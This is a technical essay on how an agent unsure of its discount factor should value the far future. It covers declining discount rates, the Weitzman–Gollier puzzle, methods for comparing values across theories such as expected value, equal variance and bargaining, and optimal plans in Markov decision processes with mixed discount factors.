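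Two distributions with the same average rate can therefore have very different totals. The distributions with α = 1, β = 25 and α = 2, β = 50 both have a mean of 4% a year. By year 100 they imply similar rates, 0.8% for the first and 1.3% for the second, but the first gives an infinite total and the second a total of 50 years. A constant 4% gives 25 years. The totals differ because the first distribution gives more weight to rates very close to zero, and few people could confidently state their credence in a rate of 0.01%.

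Cropper and colleagues mention an alternative to averaging differing opinions, Geoffrey Heal's proposal to use the median rate, which would win a majority vote. An agent that applied this rule to its own candidate discount rates would ignore its 1% credence in 0.999 and discount at 0.9. The rule may be fair among voters, but it is hard to defend when the uncertainty is about survival, because even a 1% chance of lasting a long time is a chance to collect more rewards.

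### Losses without limit

Weitzman's *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (2011) takes the role of near-zero rates further. It considers the rate of pure time preference, which measures how much less people's welfare counts merely because it comes later. Weitzman thinks an honest estimate lies somewhere between zero and roughly 1% a year, and that nobody really knows. He then assumes that the probability density of this rate is zero at a rate of zero and rises in proportion to the rate just above it. This assumption is weak because it gives very little probability to rates close to zero.

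Weitzman combines this with uncertainty about warming. Warming can cause further warming, and if this feedback is strong enough, the final temperature becomes extremely high. He makes the matching assumption about feedback, that its probability density falls to zero in proportion to the distance from the runaway level. He also assumes that harm grows with the square of the temperature rise and does not shrink as people become richer. The expected harm per year then grows without limit over time. He concludes that the expected discounted total also grows without limit as more years are counted.

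The proof does not establish that conclusion. Weitzman shows that the probability-weighted total harm becomes infinite as the discount rate approaches zero and the feedback approaches the runaway level together, and he infers that the average over all rates and feedbacks is infinite. But a quantity can become infinite at one point and still have a finite average, as 1/√x does between 0 and 1, where its average is 2. In a simple version where both probability densities rise in a straight line over a range from 0 to 1 and the physical constants equal 1, a direct calculation gives an expected discounted harm of about 3.5.

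The total stays finite because, with Weitzman's density, the averaged weight D(t) falls roughly as 1/t² at long range, while the expected harm grows only as fast as the logarithm of t. An infinite total would need either harm that grows about as fast as t or a density that is above zero at a discount rate of zero. The second condition is the one that matters for an agent that expects a steady income.

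| Credence in rates near zero | D(t) at long range | Total of a constant reward |
|---|---|---|
| None below some positive rate | Falls at least as fast as an exponential at that rate | Finite |
| Density starts at zero and rises in proportion to the rate | Falls as 1/t² | Finite |
| Density is above zero at a rate of zero | Falls as 1/t | Infinite, growing as the logarithm of time |
| Positive probability of a rate of exactly zero | Levels off at that probability | Infinite, growing in proportion to time |

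Weitzman makes the assumption in the second row and says explicitly that he does not need those in the third or fourth. An even spread over discount factors belongs in the third row.

He does not rely heavily on the infinity. He calls the model "reverse engineered" and "somewhat rigged", and suggests reading the infinite total as an "uncomfortably big number". He notes that setting a minimum rate of 0.1% a year would remove the infinity but leave a total that depends on the minimum. His warning about the minimum applies whether or not the theorem holds, as we saw when we moved the upper limit of the even spread over discount factors from 0.999 to 0.9999.

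### Rates that persist, and rates that do not

Everything above assumes that there is one true discount rate, which the agent does not know and which never changes. If the rate changed at random from step to step, the result would disappear. Suppose that at every step the discount factor independently has a 1% chance of being 0.999 and a 99% chance of being 0.9. The expected weight is then multiplied by about 0.901 at every step, however far ahead the reward is. A reward 100 steps away has an expected weight of about 0.00003, roughly 300 times less than when the agent has 1% credence in a permanent factor of 0.999.

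So an agent's discount rate declines over time if the agent is unsure about a lasting fact, such as what its goal is, but not if it faces risks that vary independently from day to day, even if it knows equally little about tomorrow's risk.

Newell and Pizer used two centuries of US data to estimate how persistent interest rates are. They found that rates could stay one or two percentage points from their long-run path for 20 to 40 years. Their best estimate is that 98% of a deviation carries over into the next year. That is so close to 100% that they could not tell from the data whether rates eventually return to an average or follow a random walk, with no pull back towards an average.

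The two models differ greatly at long range. Starting from 4%, the random walk gives an averaged forward rate of 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. If rates instead return to a long-run average, the forward rate stays above 3% for 200 years and reaches 1% only after 400. For a benefit 400 years away, allowing for uncertainty multiplies the present value by more than 40,000 under the random walk and by about 130 under the other model. When Newell and Pizer applied both models to the damage from present carbon dioxide emissions, uncertainty almost doubled the value of avoiding that damage under the random walk and raised it by 14% under the other model. They preferred the random walk because they thought recent rates were a better guide to the future than the average of the distant past.

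### Declining rates in government

Cropper and colleagues report that Britain introduced a schedule of declining discount rates in 2003 and modelled the decline on Newell and Pizer's random walk. France uses a rate of 4% for the first 30 years and 2% after that. Norway and Denmark have declining schedules too.

The French figures illustrate Weitzman's argument. Cropper and colleagues note that the figures are broadly consistent with a one-in-three chance of 0.5% annual growth and a two-in-three chance of 2%. With the paper's other parameters, slow growth implies a discount rate of 2% and fast growth implies 5%, so the probability-weighted average is 4%. The schedule starts at this average and ends at the lower rate, though it drops in a single step after 30 years.

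In 2014, the United States still used constant discount rates of 3% and 7%, set by rules from 2003. Cropper and colleagues recommended that year that the government consider a declining schedule, but warned that its shape depends heavily on the estimation method. Some methods give a decline so slow that it barely matters.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets Britain's discount rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. The guidance attributes the decline to uncertainty about the future values of the rate's components. A benefit in year 125 is worth about twice as much under this schedule as under a constant 3.5% rate. Since 2018, HM Treasury has excluded costs and benefits beyond year 125 from its standard calculations.

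In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by the Treasury and published in June, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a smaller decline, with rates of 3.0%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the same three periods. They object that the existing schedule rests on old models and historic US interest rates, and they replace these with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They find that ordinary ups and downs in growth are too small and brief to produce much of a decline. Only the possibility that the economy will settle into a different long-run pattern of growth has a strong effect, lowering the rate by about 0.75 percentage points over a century and little further after that.

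For projects lasting more than 125 years, Freeman and Groom recommend directly analyzing the effects on welfare instead of relying on a standard schedule of discount rates, because over such long periods declining schedules become extremely sensitive to small changes in assumptions and any error in the rate compounds.

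## Putting patient and impatient goals on one scale

An agent that averages over candidate discount factors needs a common unit for the values they give. With 99% credence in 0.9 and 1% in 0.999, the value of spending came to 19.9, which assumes that the first candidate's total of 10 and the second's total of 1,000 are in the same unit. That assumption is right if the agent is unsure whether it will survive, but an agent unsure of its preferences must still choose an exchange rate between the candidates.

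An agent with a single discount factor never has to choose a scale for its values, because multiplying them all by 50, or by a thousandth, leaves its ranking of plans unchanged. Economists face the same problem of scale when they compare different people's preferences. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who chooses between coffee and tea, and Bob, who chooses between beer and vodka. We can learn from a person's choices how strong one of their preferences is compared with another of their own, but not that Alice cares twice as much about her drink as Bob does about his.

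Putting discount factors on one scale requires a positive constant for each candidate, which multiplies all of that candidate's weights. The average depends only on the product of this constant and the agent's credence in the candidate. Multiplying the weights of 0.999 by ten therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying the odds on 0.999 by ten, so an observer who saw only the choices could not tell which had happened.

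### Where to fix the unit

The date-0 scale gives a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t. The total-weight scale multiplies this by 1−γ, so the weights for each candidate γ sum to one over all time. On this second scale, an immediate reward has a weight of 0.1 under γ = 0.9 and 0.001 under γ = 0.999. The agent could also choose a later step T and use a weight of γ^(t−T), so that a unit of reward at step T counts the same under every candidate.

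Suppose the agent in build-or-spend must choose now and permanently. Under a discount factor of 0.9, building is worth 7.6 less than spending, and under 0.999 it is worth 960 more. If p is the credence in 0.999, building is better on the date-0 scale when 960p > 7.6(1−p), so p must exceed about 0.8%. The total-weight scale divides the loss by 10 and the gain by 1,000, giving 0.757 and 0.960, so p must exceed about 44%.

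| Where a unit counts the same | Credence in 0.999 needed to build | Share of all weight that 0.999 holds, at 1% credence | Step after which 0.999 outweighs 0.9, at 1% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now (date-0 scale) | 0.8% | 50% | 44 |
| Step 20 | 6% | 11% | 64 |
| Summed over all time (total-weight scale) | 44% | 1% | 88 |
| Step 100 | 99.6% | 0.003% | 144 |

An agent with equal credence in the two candidates builds under the first three scales and spends under the last. For this pair, the total-weight scale leads to the same choices as a scale with its unit at about step 44.

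The last column shows why the patient candidate still has most of the weight in the far future on every scale. The weight from 0.9 shrinks by about 10% per step relative to the weight from 0.999, so multiplying it by a constant only moves the crossover. But the decision to build depends on the total weight, and the patient candidate's share of it ranges from half to almost nothing, depending on the scale. On the total-weight scale, a candidate's share always equals its credence.

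MacAskill and colleagues describe a close parallel in ethics. Average utilitarianism judges a population by its average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism by the sum. Someone unsure which is right might assume that the two theories agree about the value of changes in a world with one person. In a world of billions, changes then matter so much more under total utilitarianism that it decides almost every choice, even if the person thinks it is probably false. If the theories agree instead about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism decides almost every choice. Similarly, the patient goal decides almost every choice if the unit is fixed at step 0, and the impatient goal does if it is fixed at step 100.

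Both main scales have an odd implication. On the date-0 scale, a patient goal involves a hundred times as much total concern as an impatient one. On the total-weight scale, the patient goal gives a reward today a hundredth of the weight the impatient goal does. A person who has grown more patient might describe the change as caring more about next year or as caring less about this afternoon.

The choice of scale also matters for the agent that thinks every discount factor between 0 and 1 equally likely. On the date-0 scale, its averaged weights were 1/(1+t), and every steady income had an infinite total. On the total-weight scale they become

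∫₀¹ (1−γ)γ^t dγ = 1/((t+1)(t+2))

These weights add up to one. The rate still falls towards zero at long range, but everything from step 20 onwards now carries only 1/21 of the total weight. Spending is worth 1 and building is worth 2/21, about 0.095, so the agent would build only if doing so multiplied its income by more than 21.

### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

Economists ran into the question of where to fix the unit when they discounted at uncertain interest rates. Weitzman averaged the present values of a future payoff. Gollier looked at the same investment from the other end. He asked how much the money would have grown to by the date of the payoff if someone had invested it elsewhere, and averaged those amounts. Suppose a project costs δ now and pays ε at date t, and the rate is rᵢ with probability pᵢ. The two tests are

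Weitzman: accept if ε × Σ pᵢe^(−rᵢt) ≥ δ

Gollier: accept if ε ≥ δ × Σ pᵢe^(rᵢt)

The two tests agree when the discount rate is known, but they can give very different answers when several rates are possible. In Newell and Pizer's example, $1,000 is due in 200 years and the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. By Weitzman's test, the $1,000 is worth $68 today. By Gollier's, it is worth about a sixth of a cent, because a dollar invested today would grow to $7.39 at 1% and about $1.2 million at 7%, an average of about $601,000. The implied discount rates are 1.35% for Weitzman's test and 6.65% for Gollier's. For more distant payoffs, Weitzman's rate falls towards 1% and Gollier's rises towards 7%.

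Each test assumes that a dollar counts the same in both possible futures at one date. For Weitzman that date is today, and for Gollier it is the date of the payoff. The most patient candidate dominates the far future on any fixed scale, and Gollier's result is consistent with this rule because his scale moves with the payoff. If he had fixed the unit at year 200 and compared payoffs in years 1,000 and 1,001, the 1% rate would have dominated that comparison too.

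Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the dispute together by asking what the money is worth to the people who receive it. Their model has a single representative consumer, whose utility depends on consumption at every date. The decision about the project comes just before everyone learns the rate of return r, which then stays constant forever. The consumer plans saving and spending to suit that rate. Under the best plan, one more dollar today is worth as much to the consumer as e^(rt) more dollars at date t, because the consumer could swap one for the other by saving.

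The project is worthwhile if the expected gain in utility at date t is at least as large as the expected loss today. The swap condition lets us express both sides in today's dollars, which gives Weitzman's formula, or in dollars at date t, which gives Gollier's. Unlike in the original formulas, each probability is also weighted by how much a dollar is worth in that future at the chosen date. With these adjusted probabilities, the two formulas give the same rate for every t, and that rate falls towards the lowest possible rate as t grows.

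In the $1,000 example, if utility is the logarithm of consumption, people spend the same amount at the start whatever the rate turns out to be, so a dollar today is worth the same in both futures. The adjustment therefore leaves Weitzman's probabilities at a half each and his answer at $68. After 200 years, however, people in the 7% future consume about 160,000 times as much as people in the 1% future, and an extra dollar is worth that much less to them. This cuts the weight of the 7% future in Gollier's average from a half to about six in a million. The average amount a dollar grows to falls from $601,000 to $14.78, so Gollier's answer is $1,000 divided by $14.78, which is also $68.

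In *Discounting for Public Policy*, Greaves (2017) finds wide agreement among economists that something like Weitzman's original conclusion is correct, although they still disagree about why and under what conditions.

### When the unknown is a preference

Gollier and Weitzman can compare a dollar in the rich future with a dollar in the poor one because the same utility function applies in both. But for an agent unsure of its preferences, each candidate set of preferences is a separate utility function.

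The same algebra works if the agent gives each candidate a constant kᵢ and compares the payoff's value, ε × Σ pᵢkᵢγᵢ^t, with the value of what it gives up at date 0, δ × Σ pᵢkᵢ. If it adjusts the probabilities as Gollier and Weitzman do, the two methods again agree, whether it calculates values at date 0 or date t, and the rate still falls towards the lowest candidate. But the agent has to supply the constants kᵢ at the start, and those are what it was missing. In the economic model, the consumer's spending plan shows how much a dollar is worth in each future. When the candidates are different preferences, no spending plan can do this, because each candidate would lead to a different plan.

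So the resolution supports the claim about the far future but doesn't determine how much the far future counts in total. It is equally compatible with the 0.8% and 44% thresholds.

The value of resources might still give us the constants. Suppose a patient and an impatient consumer have the same starting wealth, face the same known return, can save freely, and have logarithmic utility discounted by their own γ. A little extra starting wealth is worth 100 times as much to the consumer with γ = 0.999 as to the one with γ = 0.9 on the date-0 scale, but the same to both on the total-weight scale. That gives some reason to prefer the total-weight scale if a marginal unit of resources ought to count equally for every candidate. This is a fairness assumption, though, and other utility functions would lead to a different scale.

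### Maximising expected value

The agent's problem is a specific case of moral uncertainty, the problem of what to do when unsure which moral theory is true. According to *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), the most popular answer is to maximise expected value, weighting each theory's verdict by one's credence in it. Supporters of this approach argue that people already handle uncertainty about facts this way, and that it would be odd to treat uncertainty about values differently without a good reason.

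Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the two cases differ because a gambler can measure every outcome at a casino in dollars, while theories that disagree about what matters may have no common measure. They also think someone torn between theories should look for a good compromise more than a good gamble.

A more common complaint is that under expected value, a theory with a tiny credence can decide everything if the stakes it assigns are large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer. Because about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, even though she believes the project is almost certainly worthless.

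On the date-0 scale, if the patient candidate in build-or-spend is a discount factor of 0.99999 instead of 0.999, a credence of about one in 13,000 is enough to make building better. With 0.999999, about one in 130,000 is enough. However small the credence, some candidate is patient enough to override all the others. On the total-weight scale, building needs a credence of at least 43%, however patient the candidate.

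Even so, the total-weight scale doesn't always stop a small credence in patience from deciding what the agent does. It limits how much a candidate discount factor can gain from patience alone, but not how much building can multiply the agent's income. If building took 200 steps and multiplied income by 1,000, spending would still be better under a discount factor of 0.9, because a reward 200 steps away keeps less than a billionth of its value. But a credence of about 0.12% in 0.999 would be enough to make the agent build.

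Fanaticism may not be a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that any rule that avoids it must be timid, meaning that it sometimes forbids accepting a slightly lower chance of a payoff, however much larger the payoff becomes. An agent that might have a patient goal could also reasonably think that most of what it cares about lies far in the future. This defence is stronger when there is a fact about how the candidate goals compare. If the agent chose the date-0 scale for convenience, the one-in-13,000 threshold is partly a consequence of that choice.

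### Following the most credible candidate

An agent could avoid the problem of units by acting on whichever candidate it thinks most likely, because it would never need to compare 0.9's values with 0.999's. In build-or-spend, it would build if its credence in 0.999 were above 50% and spend if it were below.

This rule, which philosophers call "my favourite theory", depends on how the agent divides up its candidates. Suppose it has 40% credence in 0.999 and 20% in each of 0.89, 0.9 and 0.91. The agent builds, because 0.999 is the most credible single candidate. But the other three are nearly the same, all favour spending, and together have 60% of its credence. If the agent treated them as one candidate, it would spend.

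The difficulty is worse when the candidates form a continuous range. An agent that thinks all discount factors between 0 and 1 are equally likely has no favourite. But if it states the same beliefs in terms of the discount rate r, their probability density is e^(−r), which is highest at r = 0, so the most credible rate is zero, or complete patience. Merely restating its beliefs would therefore lead the agent to build, even though it has 96.6% credence in discount factors that favour spending.

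The rule also doesn't take into account how much is at stake. With 49% credence in a discount factor of 0.999, the agent would refuse a 200-step build that multiplied its income by 1,000. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that in some sequences of choices, the rule leads to results that are worse in expectation according to every theory the person has any credence in. He argues that the same happens with several other approaches that avoid comparing value across theories, including the equal-variance method described next.

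### Giving each candidate an equal say

MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling the theories so that every theory's values for the options have the same variance, and then maximising expected value. Variance measures how far the values spread around their average. They aim to give equal influence to theories with equal credence, which they call the principle of equal say.

They give two arguments for using variance instead of another measure of spread. In the first, a theory's values for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that is indifferent between all the options has no influence on any decision, and it lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal. Distance from that line is therefore a natural measure of influence, and it is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The second argument comes from the study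 of voting. If we know nothing about how credence will be divided among theories, a tiny increase in credence in any theory should improve the expected choice, as judged by that theory, by the same amount for every theory. Variance is the only measure for which this holds.

MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of distance or voting power lead to other measures, including one that equalises the gap between the best and worst option. They reject that measure using the example of Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism that puts upper and lower limits on value and 1% in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. With equal gaps, a lie is as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. Equal variance gives the absolute theory less influence because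 that theory sorts nearly every option into two groups. They call their preference for variance tentative, and a collaborator on the project wrote in a forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, that the search for a principled method had in a certain sense failed.

Build-or-spend has only two options, so equal variance makes the gap between them the same size under both candidates, and the agent builds when its credence in 0.999 is above 50%. But the result depends on which other options are available. Suppose the agent can also do nothing and earn nothing forever, which is the worst option under both candidates. Rescaling over all three options raises the credence needed to build to about 60%, because adding the third widens the spread much more under 0.999 than under 0.9. An agent with 55% credence in 0.999 would then switch from building to spending because of an option it would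 never take. To avoid this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among options that no other option beats under every candidate.

Rescaling separately for each decision can also send an agent in circles. Suppose the agent has equal credence in discount factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and chooses between pairs of these options:

- A: 10 now
- B: nothing now, 50 after one step, then a loss of 50
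- C: 22 after one step

| Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 19.8 |

When there are only two options, equalizing variance in effect gives each candidate one vote. The agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by two votes to one. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every method that rescales within single decisions produces such cycles.

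For this reason, and because some decisions have higher stakes under one theory than under another, they prefer to measure the variance across all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by how likely it originally thought each one was. This gives one fixed scale and no cycles. But for patience, the scale depends entirely on which decisions the agent regards as typical.

| What varies between typical options | Constant that multiplies a candidate's date-0 weights | Credence in 0.999 needed to build |
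|---|---|---|
| The size of a reward now | 1 (the date-0 scale) | 0.8% |
| The reward at every step, each varying independently | √(1−γ²) | 7% |
| The size of a steady income that lasts forever | 1−γ (the total-weight scale) | 44% |

So the method can justify either of the main scales, or one in between. An agent that mostly expects one-off choices about the present will readily build, because a long-term investment is unusually important by its patient standard.

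MacAskill and colleagues also report an objection to giving theories equal say. Theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, the calculation should reflect that. They disagree with each other about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. If there is no fact about how theories compare, MacAskill and colleagues suggest that equal say may still be a good way for an agent to choose a scale.

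### Bargaining between candidates

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a rule that needs no common scale. It treats the agent's decision as a negotiation in which each theory has a representative. They use a solution due to the mathematician John Nash, adjusted for credence. The agent picks the option, or lottery between options, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values of the choice under the two theories, p₁ and p₂ are the credences in those theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point, the outcome if the representatives failed to agree. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a constant multiplies the whole expression by a constant, so the best choice stays the same. Splitting a theory into two identical copies also leaves the best choice unchanged, so the objection to following the favourite theory does not apply.

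For build-or-spend, suppose the disagreement point gives each candidate its worst outcome, which is building under 0.9 and spending under 0.999. If the agent builds with probability x, the gain over disagreement is proportional to x for the patient candidate and to 1−x for the impatient one. The agent maximises x^p(1−x)^(1−p), where p is its credence in 0.999, which gives x = p. With 1% credence in 0.999, it should build with probability 1%.

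The answer changes if the disagreement point is earning nothing forever. The agent should then spend for certain if its credence in 0.999 is below 44%, use a lottery between 44% and 86%, and build for certain above that. The 44% is the same as on the total-weight scale because, when values are measured from zero, each goal's value of building has the same ratio to its value of spending on both scales. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possible disagreement points and find no compelling reason to choose one. The negotiation is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if it broke down.

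Bargaining resists fanaticism better than expected value does, because larger values don't give a candidate discount factor more influence, but it is not immune. Suppose disagreement were disastrous under a discount factor of 0.9, with a value of about −750 compared with 10 for spending, but no worse than spending under 0.999. Then 1% credence in 0.999 would be enough to make the agent build for certain, because the representative of 0.9, even with 99% of the credence, would find almost any concession better than disagreement.

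Bargaining favours a compromise when one is available. Suppose the agent can also do a smaller build that takes 5 steps and raises its income to 1.5 units. This is nearly as good as spending under 0.9, and about halfway between spending and the full build under 0.999. If disagreement again leaves each candidate with its worst outcome, bargaining selects the smaller build when the credence in 0.999 is between about 15% and 51%. Maximising expected value on the total-weight scale selects it between 19% and 58%, so the two methods do not always differ much.

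Lotteries are the less attractive part of the proposal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor, James, who is torn between poverty and animal welfare charities and wants to split his money. Bargaining lets him do so, but tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one charity is just as acceptable under it. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be happy with the coin. Anyone worried about an agent that gathers power would presumably also distinguish a 1% chance that it builds with everything it has from a certainty that it invests 1% of its income.

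Kaczmarek and colleagues start from proportional division, in which each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory, and representatives can trade. If building can be done on a small scale, an agent with 1% credence in a discount factor of 0.999 would give up 1% of its income for 20 steps and earn 1.01 units per step afterwards. If the agent must build fully or not at all, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose either holding a lottery or taking the option with the best chance of winning it. Under the second proposal, the agent builds only when its credence in 0.999 is above 50%, which is also the result of following the favourite theory here.

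The main technical objection to bargaining is that its answers depend on whether the agent considers its decisions separately or together. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories, one that puts most of the weight on the donation and one that puts most of it on the killing. If she considers the decisions separately, under bargaining she should toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, she should let the two die and donate to reduce extinction risk, which follows each theory on the decision it weights most. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected value, but they call the question open in the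 published version of the paper, from 2024.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that an agent should treat as its options the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, but no human can settle a plan for a whole lifetime in advance. An agent that can plan further ahead therefore has more to bargain over. In particular, it can make more of the obvious trade between patient and impatient candidates, in which the impatient one decides most of what happens early and the patient one most of what happens late.

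## Finding the best plan, and whether the agent keeps to it

The thresholds so far, such as the 0.8% credence that makes building better on the date-0 scale, apply when the agent makes one permanent choice between spending and building. But most investments can be postponed, and an agent may do better by spending first, while rewards still have noticeable value under a discount factor of 0.9, and building later, when giving up rewards loses almost no value under that factor. This plan works only if the agent builds when the time comes.

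From here on, the agent in build-or-spend can start building at any step. It uses the date-0 scale, and any build it starts runs to completion.

### The best time to start

Suppose the agent is thinking of starting at step s and considers waiting one more step. Waiting earns it 1 unit at step s. The doubled income then arrives one step later, which costs it 2 units at step s+20. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

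D(s) > 2 × D(s+20)

The agent should wait as long as 20 more steps of delay would cut a reward's weight by more than half. With a single discount factor γ, 20 steps of delay always multiply the weight by γ^20, so the answer is the same at every s. An agent sure that γ is 0.9 waits forever, and one sure that γ is 0.999 starts at once. An agent that gives some credence to both values has a discount rate that falls with distance, so it should wait at first and then start.

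With 5% credence in a discount factor of 0.999, the weight at step 25 is 0.1170 and twice the weight at step 45 is 0.1122, so the agent should still wait. At step 26 the two numbers are 0.1101 and 0.1104, so it should start. With 1% credence it should start at step 42, and with a credence of one in a million, at step 131.

If the agent can build later, the best plan includes building at any credence above zero, and a smaller credence only changes when building starts. The choice of scale also matters less than in the now-or-never case. Switching to the total-weight scale moves the best start from step 42 to step 86 for an agent with 1% credence in 0.999, whereas it raised the now-or-never threshold from 0.8% to 44%.

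### Why the later part of the plan is patient

Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved a general version of this result in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994). They study MDPs in which the agent maximises a sum of totals of discounted reward, each with its own discount factor and possibly its own reward function. An agent that averages over candidate discount factors is a special case, in which every total uses the same reward function, multiplied by the agent's credence in that discount factor.

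With one discount factor, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same situation, whatever the date. They first show that with several, there may be no unchanging policy that comes close to the best plan, even if the agent can choose its actions at random. Build-or-spend is a mild example. An unchanging policy there can spend forever, build at once, or start building with the same chance at every step.

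| Plan, with 5% credence in 0.999 | Value |
|---|---|
| Spend forever | 59.5 |
| Build at once | 100.3 |
| Start building with a 3.2% chance at each step (the best fixed chance) | 104.3 |
| Spend until step 26, then build | 105.8 |

Every unchanging policy falls short of the best plan by at least 1.5 units. The best plan must depend on the time step, because the agent's situation is the same at step 25 as at step 0, but the right action is about to change.

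The second result is that when the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is always an optimal plan that stops changing at some step. Carmon (2007) goes through the argument in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, a student report that Shwartz supervised, and explains that after a finite time, every action in an optimal plan must also be optimal for an agent that has only the largest discount factor.

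The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some late step n the best plan includes an action that is not optimal under the largest factor, γ₁. Under γ₁, that action loses at least some minimum amount, the smallest loss that any single wrong action can cause. Under any other factor γ₂, the action might bring a gain, but no more than the difference between the best and worst possible totals. Relative to the loss, this gain shrinks in proportion to (γ₂/γ₁)^n. Eventually, even the largest possible gain is smaller than the smallest possible loss, so a plan containing the action cannot be the best one. The argument needs finite numbers of states and actions because otherwise wrong actions might cause ever smaller losses, with no minimum above zero.

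In build-or-spend, the smallest loss under 0.999 comes from delaying building by one step, which loses 0.96 units, or 0.048 after multiplying by the 5% credence. The largest gain under 0.9 is the 7.57 units by which spending beats building, or 7.19 after multiplying by the 95% credence. Each step of delay shrinks this gain relative to the loss by a factor of 0.9/0.999, so the gain takes 48 steps to fall below the loss. The formula guarantees that the best plan starts building by step 48. The best plan actually starts at step 26, because the formula allows for the largest possible gain under 0.9, while waiting one more step gains only a tenth of that.

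If several actions are equally good under the largest discount factor, the agent compares them under the second largest, then the third, and so on. Carmon points out that changing the largest factor very slightly would avoid such ties, but that the date when the plan stops changing would then move towards infinity. Near-ties also delay that date. If building took 692 steps, the longest that is still worthwhile under 0.999, an agent with 5% credence in that factor should wait until step 97 to start.

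Carmon also shows that the rule applies to discount factors, not to candidates. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 6 per step, or move up, earning nothing on the way and 8 per step afterwards. With a factor of 0.75, both are worth 24. One candidate discounts by an equal mixture of 0.75^n and 0.25^n, and staying is better under this candidate because the 0.25^n part breaks the tie. A second candidate discounts by 0.25^n alone, but its reward function pays 100 per step for being up. The first candidate's weights become vastly larger than the second's as time passes, yet the best plan is always to move up. The two options are tied under 0.75^n, so the 0.25^n parts decide, and the second candidate's large reward for being up outweighs the first candidate's preference for staying.

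### When the list of candidates is infinite

*Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) extends the result to some infinite lists of discount factors. The list must run from largest to smallest, starting with a factor below 1, and the weights must add up properly. The proof also bounds the number of factors that can matter for breaking ties. In a problem with S states, two policies that have the same values under 2S−1 different discount factors have the same values under all of them.

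Hyperbolic discount functions are outside this class. An agent that thinks every discount factor between 0 and 1 equally likely has the weights 1/(1+t), and it has no largest candidate discount factor for its later choices to follow. The rule for waiting still gives an answer in build-or-spend. The weight at step s is more than twice the weight at step s+20 before step 19 and exactly twice at step 19, so the agent should start at step 19 or 20. Build-or-spend is simple enough that a plan with an unchanging later part exists even without a largest candidate.

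Outside the class, there may be no such plan. Carmon and Shwartz use a discount function whose weight at step t is 0.45^t, doubled when t is a multiple of six. The agent repeatedly chooses between a two-step loop with a reward of 3 and a four-step loop with a reward of 4. Always taking the short loop is worth 6.79, and always taking the long one is worth 8.17. Carmon's report gives a plan worth 8.19, which alternates between the loops so that the agent always returns in time for the doubled weight. A steadily falling discount function is therefore not enough to make an agent's behaviour settle down. A mixture of a few constant factors is enough, because its discount rate approaches a fixed value.

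Complete patience causes a different difficulty. In *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* (1992), Krass, Filar and Sinha combine a discounted total with the long-run average reward, and find that an optimal policy may not exist. In build-or-spend, suppose one candidate is 0.9 and the other cares only about the long-run average. Any starting date gives a long-run average of 2, so delay makes no difference under the patient candidate. Under 0.9, each further step of delay is an improvement, so there is always a better, later starting date. But never starting lowers the average to 1. The agent can get as close to the best value as it likes by starting very late, but no plan achieves it.

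In *Mixed Criteria*, a survey of this field, Feinberg and Shwartz therefore find it more natural to represent a long-term goal by a discount factor close to 1 than by an average. If the factor is 0.99999 instead of 0.999, an agent with 1% credence in it should start at step 41.

### Work and play

A best plan exists, but an agent might not follow it. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this problem using an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

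| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent prefers to play today and start working tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and plans to work the day after. It therefore plays forever, although every day it calculates that this is the worst of the four plans.

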